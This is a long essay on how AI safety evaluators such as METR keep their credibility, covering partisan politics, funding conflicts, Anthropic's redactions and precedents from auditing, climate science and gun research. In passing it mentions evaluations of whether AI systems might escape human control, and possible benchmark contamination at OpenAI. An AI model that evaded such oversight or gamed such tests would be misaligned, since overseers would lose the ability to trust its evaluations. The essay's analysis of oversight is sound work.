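AI safety advocates disagree about whether this matters. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted on a forum where many of them write, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then, between television interviews, tweets about zoning reform. People would doubt that she believed in the asteroid. According to the essay, AI safety groups must do politics because they want laws and treaties, but they should drop all other causes, endorse nobody except perhaps over AI safety, and cultivate allies in both parties.

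The experiments on academics' political posts support this advice about side causes. The evidence is weaker for the essay's claim that climate activists confirmed Republican suspicions by weighing in on every fashionable cause. Research on climate opinion points more to prominent Democrats and the remedies they proposed. One reader replied that AI safety should have joined the left, whose distrust of commercial motives might have kept more safety-minded people from going to work for AI companies.

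In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public. He wants some of that money to go into politics, but worries that it will flow through a few closely linked organizations, which opponents can easily describe and attack. He argues that in the Bores race, each side's spending provoked the other's, and the favourite won anyway. He also says that such spending has scared politicians away from AI, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on it.

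Leicht thinks the main groups have taken on their allies' causes as well. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would have set federal safety rules in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran adverts against Trahan that hardly mentioned the bill's safety rules and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. Leicht liked the draft, and concedes that waiting for a better deal was a reasonable strategy for the group. But he objects that a politician with a new idea about AI safety may now keep quiet. He would rather see many separate organizations, including some that conservatives would recognize as their own.

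On the other side, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that partisan support does little harm to an issue that is already popular. Trump gave way on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the public disliked both. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users on X said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely thinks Trump will act on AI only if the issue becomes much more prominent, and that partisans could help because many of the people with large audiences are partisans. He favours funding groups on the right for the same reason.

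Some of the evidence supports Lovely. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage, even though Democrats had made data centres a campaign issue. Trump signed his accord with the AI companies about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. But people can vote against a noisy building nearby without believing anything about rogue AI. Coppock's work on party cues also counts against Lovely's general claim, since one party's support for a policy tended to lower approval among the other's voters. And Lovely allows an exception for funders who are famous partisans, such as George Soros. Anthropic's chief executive, whom Trump has attacked in public, may be becoming such a figure for Republicans.

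The two sides agree that conservative groups should get money, but they disagree on two factual questions. One is whether Republicans will stop supporting AI rules if Democrats champion them. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, so pollsters could ask the same Republicans about outside audits every few months, randomly varying whether the question names a Democratic sponsor, sponsors from both parties or no sponsor. If Lovely is right, the sponsor will make little difference and support will hold. A steady decline would favour his opponents, especially if it were steepest when the question named a Democrat. Without varying the sponsor, pollsters couldn't tell whether Republicans were reacting against Democrats or following Trump.

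The second question is whether a group's election spending makes people doubt what it and its associates report. Researchers could show people a real test result from an evaluator, tell half of them that the evaluator's funder had also paid for campaign adverts, and ask everyone, immediately and a month later, how likely the result is to be true. To test Leicht's argument about counterspending, a funder could pair similar districts, run the adverts in one of each pair, chosen at random, and see whether opponents respond and whether local politicians stop talking about AI.

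An evaluator has little to gain from endorsing anyone, since endorsements lowered trust in the experiments and showed no sign of persuading people. A campaign group might accept that loss in exchange for votes in Congress. But the rangers' endorsement of Trump also lowered trust in park rangers who had endorsed nobody, and people who can't tell one AI safety group from another may likewise trust evaluators less after a campaign group makes an endorsement.

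## Funding, conflicts of interest and the independence of evaluators

An evaluator that never endorses anyone can still lose credibility because of who pays it and whom its staff know. These ties can cause real bias, where they change what the evaluator reports, and perceived bias, where an audience thinks they do. Either can occur without the other, since funding can influence researchers whom everyone trusts, and audiences may stop trusting honest researchers after learning who funds them.

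### What company money does to research and to readers

Medicine has the best evidence that funding actually biases results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues, writing for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. They did no worse on most of the standard checks of method, so a careful reader would not have spotted the bias. A sponsor can get a favourable result without cheating, for example by testing its drug against a weak competitor or by never paying for a trial that might go badly.

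People also unknowingly favor whoever hired them. In a 2010 study, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked volunteers to estimate a company's value while playing the auditor of either its buyer or its seller. The sellers' auditors gave higher figures than the buyers' auditors, even in private estimates, when the researchers paid them to be accurate.

Readers trust company-funded research less, even when its methods are good. In a study published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying both the funder and the quality of the trial. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were roughly halved when the summary listed a drug company as the funder instead of the government's National Institutes of Health. The drop was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

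John Besley and colleagues (2017) tested whether people see a company's research as fairer when it has respectable partners. They described a research project on a food-related health risk and varied who was running it, using every combination of a university, a government agency, a non-profit and a large food company. People judged the partnership less fair when it included the company. About three-quarters had something negative to say about partnerships with the company, compared with just over a quarter for those without it, and adding the other partners did little to offset this. If the same is true of AI, many people will see a joint project between an evaluator, a university and Anthropic as Anthropic's project. But the participants knew little more than the partners' names, and an organization with a long record might do better.

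Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict than when they didn't. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough. An evaluator still has to disclose its ties, because opponents will find them anyway, but it shouldn't expect disclosure to make the ties harmless.

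### Two research bodies that industry paid for

The American motor industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 because each doubted the other's research on vehicle exhaust. They agreed to split the core budget about equally. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom Richard Nixon had fired. One committee of scientists chooses the questions and the research teams. A review committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising the studies, judges each final report. The institute publishes the report and the critique together whatever the result, and takes no position on policy.

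The design had its hardest test in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults and reported in 1993 that the death rate, adjusted for smoking and other factors, was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied on this study, and a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality, but they agreed to let the institute bring in a new team.

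The institute chose a group under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the data files, recalculated the result and then tested other explanations. In 2000 it reported a figure of 28%, compared with Harvard's 26%. It also found that the risk was greater for people with less education, and that deaths rose with sulphur dioxide as well as with fine particles.

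The institute confirmed the evidence for stricter pollution limits even though car makers had paid half its costs, which made the finding more credible. Its main audience was regulators and company scientists who had been reading its critiques for years, unlike the participants in Besley's experiment, who had only read a list of partners. The finding did not satisfy everyone, and in 2013 the Republican chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind it.

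The tobacco companies founded their own research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, in 1954 and announced it in a "Frank Statement" that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was distinguished, and an advisory board of outside scientists awarded its grants, many of them for sound work by respected researchers. But much of that work concerned the general causes of cancer and had little to do with cigarettes. Industry lawyers also picked "special projects" that the board never reviewed. The companies closed the council after their 1998 settlement with the states, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public about smoking.

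An outsider checking the council's grants one by one would have found little wrong with most of them. The bias was in the choice of questions, and all the sponsors wanted the same answer. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors had opposing interests, because the car makers lost if the research exaggerated the harm and the EPA lost if it understated it.

A similar institute for AI would need a sponsor that suffers when evaluators are too lenient. The federal government is a doubtful candidate because the White House both promotes and supervises the industry. Insurers might do better if they end up paying for the damage AI causes. American car insurers already fund crash tests for this reason, through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

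### METR's money

METR accepts no money from companies. The donors listed on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

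AI companies give METR free tokens, the units of text used to measure and bill model use. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several donors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR needs some tokens to test models, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Free engineering tokens from Anthropic are in tension with that standard. METR could solve most of the problem by publishing what the tokens would have cost and paying for those it uses on its own engineering.

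The companies also control access to their models. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, 12 of them made in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download. METR can study such models without permission, but it needs a company's cooperation to see inside Anthropic or OpenAI. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite, even if it takes no money from the company.

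In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the policy and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures".

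METR is part of a wider effort to write common rules for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which METR used for a report in May 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. Under the standard, evaluators report whether their staff work for the company at the same time, but not whether they have just left it or are about to join, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks and correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The standard also lets an AI company hold a stake in an evaluator that assesses its rival, if the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested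 in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026.

### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started to receive the employee-like access Amodei promised in his September essay. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

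METR's earlier work with Anthropic gave it less independence. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions. For the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026), METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions, and METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

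METR used that right on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and had held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

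METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

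Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

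Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help a rival a lot. But the right to redact would also let Anthropic hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell why a passage was removed. They have to take METR's word, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more than they would if anyone could rerun the analysis. Anthropic's power to redact any non-public information is also broader than many evaluators think proper. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and a member of METR's policy staff, calls for a time limit on redactions and would allow them only for listed purposes such as security and intellectual property.

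The Harvard researchers also had evidence they could not publish. The Health Effects Institute gave it to a second team, and Anthropic could do the same with the redacted material. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on safety. If its staff read the unredacted report and confirmed that the evidence supports METR's conclusions, Byrne's committee would have a second opinion without seeing any trade secrets. However, METR receives money from the AI Security Institute, so a sceptic might prefer a body with no link to either side.

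### The critics' case and the funding chain

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because of METR's social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges credits METR with candour but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside. METR also had only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic could dismiss it at any time.

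Some White House officials also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

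Gyges also traces a chain of money from Anthropic's investors to METR. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, was among the investors Anthropic named when it announced its first funding round in 2021. Coefficient Giving published grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments. Gyges reports that a RAND programme then gave METR ten million dollars, and suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's list of donors does not name RAND or Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". The public record supports the early part of the chain, but the suspected arrangement with RAND is a guess. METR and RAND had shared an award from the Audacious Project in 2024, so they had an ordinary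 reason to work together.

Some of METR's donors have more direct links to AI companies. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round. It also thanks Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who invested in the same round. METR's rule covers the employees of AI companies but not their investors. Its website doesn't give the amount of each donation, so readers can't tell how much of METR's work these donors pay for.

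METR's published work gives some evidence that such donors would not make it go easy on Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

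A suspicious reader should give the May review more weight than the November finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast. The November finding suits everyone the critics accuse, because an investor might welcome rapid progress and a person who fears AI might be alarmed by it. In the May review, METR called Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, which benefits nobody at the company.

The tobacco council's history suggests looking for bias in METR's choice of questions as well as in its answers. METR mainly studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, the danger that many of its donors worry about most. Donors who cared more about fraud or children's safety might have funded a different kind of evaluator. METR is open about this focus, and its figures may be accurate. But when politicians hear mostly about loss of control from evaluators, that is partly because of what donors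 chose to fund.

### Evaluators that take company money

Apollo Research disagrees with METR about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as in larger, better-established industries, and asks the organizations Apollo works for to pay one. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

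Fees give an evaluator a reason to keep its clients happy, but METR's approach has drawbacks too. Barnes has written that the pay AI companies offer makes it hard for METR to recruit, and Gyges's complaint that METR is too small to check Anthropic is partly about money. A client that pays a published price for everything it receives also has less need to do favours, whereas free tokens are never billed. But even under Apollo's rules, the client chooses the evaluator and can choose another one next time.

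Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was late to disclose who had funded one of its benchmarks. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Epoch revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after this announcement, and it later emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that agreement.

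Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted the mistake in January 2025. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the arrangement until about the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch promised to be more open and prepared a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. When it tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10%. Epoch noted that the difference from OpenAI's figure could have innocent causes, such as a less powerful version of the model. The low score was awkward for Epoch's funder, so by the reasoning about surprising messages, publishing it should have repaired some of the damage to Epoch's credibility. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing any contract that requires it to hide who is paying.

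### How auditors and bank examiners compare

Amodei's essay cited bank supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies, and critics have compared METR with accountants. Both professions have much stricter rules about conflicts of interest than AI evaluators do, mostly because of past scandals. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and missed or tolerated the fraud that destroyed the company in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned most such consulting, required lead auditors to rotate off a client after five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

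| | Financial auditor | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of its board | The government agency | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who can end the work | The company, but it must then hire another auditor | The agency | Anthropic |
| Access to records | The company must cooperate to get a clean report | The examiner can demand them by law | What Anthropic agrees to |
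| What the public sees | A short standard opinion | Almost nothing | A long report, minus redactions |
| Staff who want a job at the company | Must leave the audit during talks, and wait a year for top finance posts | Senior examiners must wait a year | METR discloses the talks |

METR does worst on power and job offers but best on openness. Bank examiners can see nearly everything, but the law keeps their findings secret. Their independence can also fail in practice. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and denied that the dismissal had anything to do with Goldman.

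Auditors can also check accounts against rules that both sides accept. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR said much the same about itself some years ago in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which stated that the organization had never meant to claim it had audited anything. Even a perfectly independent evaluator would therefore have to rely on its own judgement, and critics would question whose judgement it was.

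The best experiment on who should pay auditors took place in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported that dirty plants were clean. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly pass a plant, and that the plants then polluted less.

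The factories in Gujarat chose their original auditors and could replace them. Payment alone was not the problem, since the new auditors were also paid. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so AI evaluations are harder to recheck. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators, though only a government could force every company to join. This would give Apollo its fair price and meet METR's objection to taking money from the company it is judging.

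Evaluators can adopt some of the auditors' rules without waiting for a law. METR could take anyone in job talks with a company off that company's assessment, publish the size of each donation and any large AI holdings its donors have, and ask an outsider to apply its reasonable-person test. Gyges would probably remain unconvinced, because Anthropic could still stop working with METR.

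## Review, openness and correction that opponents can check

A reader who can repeat an evaluator's work has less reason to care who paid for it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that professions usually adopt strict public rules when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, turned cost-benefit analysis into a fixed routine in the mid-twentieth century because rival agencies and other opponents kept challenging its dam projects. Without that opposition, its engineers could have kept relying on their own judgement.

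Rules like these can also influence people who never check the work. Few politicians read the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of Harvard's pollution data, but they could learn that a second team had reexamined the data and what it had found. This only works if someone is able to check, and the scientists at the centre of the best-known scandal in climate research had made that difficult.

### The stolen emails

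In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and put them online. The unit maintained one of the main records of global temperature. Several of its scientists had written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The IPCC is a boundary organization, meaning a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. Governments elect its leaders and approve its summaries, and volunteer scientists write its reports.

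In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph. The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that had tracked temperature until about 1960 and then stopped doing so. Jones had replaced the later measurements with thermometer readings. Many readers wrongly thought he had hidden a fall in temperature.

The university asked Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, to lead a review. His team concluded that the scientists' "rigor and honesty" were not in doubt, according to Physics Today's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty* (2010), though the team called the 1999 graph misleading. It also found that the scientists and the university had not embraced the "spirit of openness" in Britain's freedom of information law (The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report*). Jones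 had once told a sceptic that he saw no reason to share data with someone who aimed to find something wrong with it.

Russell's team then tested whether the secrecy had hidden anything. They downloaded readings from public archives, wrote their own program in less than two days and got a temperature record much like the unit's. In October 2010 they published the code, which is still available from the University of East Anglia's *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (2010). The code was more useful to sceptics than Russell's opinion of Jones's honesty, because they could use it to check the result themselves.

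The inquiries did not satisfy the critics. In *The Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a sceptical British think tank, Montford (2010) pointed out that one member of Russell's team had worked at the university for 18 years. The team interviewed the unit's scientists but took no oral evidence from their critics, and did not ask whether anyone had deleted emails. A second panel, under Lord Oxburgh, was supposed to have read papers chosen on the Royal Society's advice, but Montford found that the university had chosen them. Montford is a committed sceptic, but he accepted that flaws in the inquiries did not prove misconduct by the scientists. Hans von Storch, a climatologist who accepts that humans are warming the planet, also thought some of the inquiries had wasted a chance to restore trust.

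### The glacier error and the IPCC's reforms

In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to say Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Dutch investigators partly traced the date to a paper that gave the year as 2350, according to Wild Singapore News (2010). Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the sentence before publication, but the authors left it in. When an Indian government paper played down the melting in late 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science".

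The Dutch parliament wanted to know what else was wrong with the IPCC's report, so the country's environmental assessment agency, PBL, audited the eight regional chapters. It found no errors that undermined their main conclusions (PBL's *Key findings of IPCC on regional climate-change impacts found to be robust*). *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (Strengers, Meyer and colleagues, 2013) lists seven inaccurate statements, five of which needed only a printed correction. The most common fault, with ten cases, was an expert judgement whose reasoning an outsider could not follow. PBL also had to admit that it had supplied the wording for one error, the IPCC's statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when 55% is the share at risk of flooding.

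The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body run by national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its twelve-member committee heard from the panel's leaders and from critics such as the climatologist John Christy. The committee's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), judged the process successful overall but raised serious complaints. Drafts of the 2007 report had drawn 90,000 comments, more than its authors could answer carefully. Some authors had attached "high confidence" to claims too vague to refute. IPCC leaders had also made public statements that seemed to favour particular policies, and the committee warned that advocacy "can only hurt IPCC's credibility".

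| What the committee recommended | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science | Set one up in 2011, without the outsiders |
| An elected executive director | Kept its existing post of secretary |
| One way of describing evidence and agreement in all volumes | Issued common guidance in 2010 |
| Short replies to minor comments and full replies to major ones | Strengthened the role of review editors, but authors still answer every comment |
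| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| A communications strategy, with rules on who speaks for the panel | Adopted one in 2012 |

The IPCC also adopted a formal procedure for handling reported errors. It mostly accepted changes to how its scientists work but resisted giving outsiders a share of control. Even so, the critics thought better of this review than of the British ones. Lord Turnbull, a former head of the British civil service who wrote the foreword to Montford's report, urged the government to demand that the IPCC adopt the recommendations. He may have liked the review because it criticized the IPCC, but the review committee had also listened to critics like him.

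Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in the weeks after the emails appeared. Their paper, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, reported that the affair had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject. The share who thought the world was warming had fallen from 71% to 57% since late 2008, but there had also been a recession during that time. Jon Krosnick of Stanford thought scientists were overreacting and that cooler weather explained more of the change, according to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*. The two findings are compatible if most people barely noticed the scandal and those who did were already doubtful.

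Nobody has shown that the IPCC's reforms won any of these people back, but one critic changed his mind by doing the work himself. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the existing temperature records, so he assembled a team to build a new one from far more weather stations. A foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch provided some of the money. The new record closely matched the old ones, and in 2012 Muller called himself a converted sceptic. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, had promised to accept Muller's result even if it proved him wrong, but he rejected it when it came out.

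### RAND's gun policy project

RAND began its Gun Policy in America project in 2016, when the federal government was funding little research on guns. Its reviewers decided in advance which laws and outcomes to cover and which studies would count. *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) excluded studies that only compared states with and without a law at one point in time, because such states differ in many other ways. The reviewers excluded studies for their methods, never for their findings, and then used a published scale to grade the evidence for each law's effect on each outcome.

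| Grade | What it required |
|---|---|
| No studies | Nothing met the rules |
| Inconclusive | Comparable studies disagreed, or a single study found only an uncertain effect |
| Limited | At least one study without serious flaws found a significant effect |
| Moderate | Two or more studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no equally good study contradicted them |
| Supportive | Three or more studies pointed the same way, using at least two data sets, or a rigorous experiment found the effect |

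In 2018 these rules produced grades that disappointed both sides. The top grade went to evidence that laws penalizing people who leave guns where children can reach them (child-access laws) reduce young people's gun injuries, and a moderate grade went to evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase homicides. But the evidence that banning assault weapons prevents mass shootings was inconclusive. The grades also changed as studies accumulated. Evidence about laws that make concealed-carry permits easy to get was mostly inconclusive in the 2018 edition, but by the third edition there was supportive evidence that such laws increase gun violence, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). The fifth and last scheduled edition drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND (2026)). RAND's web page for the first edition has a dated note about two corrected pages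 and a list of the editions that replaced it.

In *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called RAND's criteria for selecting studies "realistic." It quoted the findings on background checks by gun dealers, which federal law already required, and left out those on child-access and stand-your-ground laws. Despite this selective quotation, an organization that has praised a report's method will find it harder to dismiss the rest of the report later. In 2022 Aaron Brown, a statistician writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the accepted studies had run 722 statistical tests, so luck alone should have produced about 36 significant results. RAND's grades do depend heavily on significant results, and readers can weigh Brown's objection without knowing his politics or RAND's.

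Others attacked the project's funding. RAND paid for the project itself until 2018, when Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the billionaires John and Laura Arnold, took over. In *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, the gun-rights writer Lee Williams (2026) claimed that the Arnolds got what they paid for, but he did not address the method. RAND could have prevented that argument by continuing to pay for the work, but not through any of its procedures.

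RAND also surveyed gun policy experts to find out what they disagreed about. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) combines answers from 173 researchers, advocates and others, gathered in 2016 and 2020. The RAND team published its plan before the second survey. Staff at Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, and at the firearms industry's trade association reviewed the questionnaire.

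The experts fell into two camps, 147 who favoured stricter laws and 26 who favoured looser ones. The camps were far apart on some basic facts. The typical expert in the looser camp thought that getting a gun cuts the owner's risk of being murdered by 25%, while the typical expert in the stricter camp thought it raises the risk by 10%. But when Smart and colleagues compared the camps' typical estimates of how 19 policies would affect ten outcomes, the camps disagreed on the direction of the effect in only six of 190 cases. Both camps most wanted to reduce gun suicides and homicides, and their different predictions explained nearly all their disagreement about which laws were good. The researchers acknowledge that the experts may have adjusted their predictions to suit the laws they already liked. If the experts did not, better evidence could bring the camps closer.

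### Experiments on openness, uncertainty and error

Many organizations fear that admitting doubt will make them less credible. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which 5,780 people saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Stating uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. A numerical range did little or no harm. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed earlier experiments the same year and also found that error ranges were usually harmless, but that telling people experts disagreed tended to reduce belief.

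Admitting uncertainty may work best with the people a contested organization most needs to reach. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive message about Covid-19 vaccines or nuclear power, or a balanced one that included risks and gaps in the evidence. People who began with neutral or negative views trusted the balanced message more. However, those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more, even though they trusted the message less. An evaluator should choose the balanced version, though a campaign group might reasonably choose the persuasive one.

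Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024) ran five studies, with 2,034 participants, on how people respond to scientists who seem willing to admit they could be wrong. Participants trusted a scientist more, and believed the research more, when the scientist was described as having this humility than when described as lacking it. Part of the difference may come from the harm of seeming arrogant rather than the benefit of seeming humble. The results were less clear when the researchers tested statements a scientist could make to sound humble.

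Admitting a mistake is risky because it can lower trust as well as raise it. Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues (2021) found in two studies with 702 people that researchers who criticized their own work seemed more trustworthy than those who did not, mainly because refusing to do so looked bad. In a 2023 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others, news corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. Some readers first learn of an error from the correction, while others already know about it and are waiting to see whether the organization will admit it. A group with determined opponents can expect most of its errors to come out, so it should correct them before its opponents expose them.

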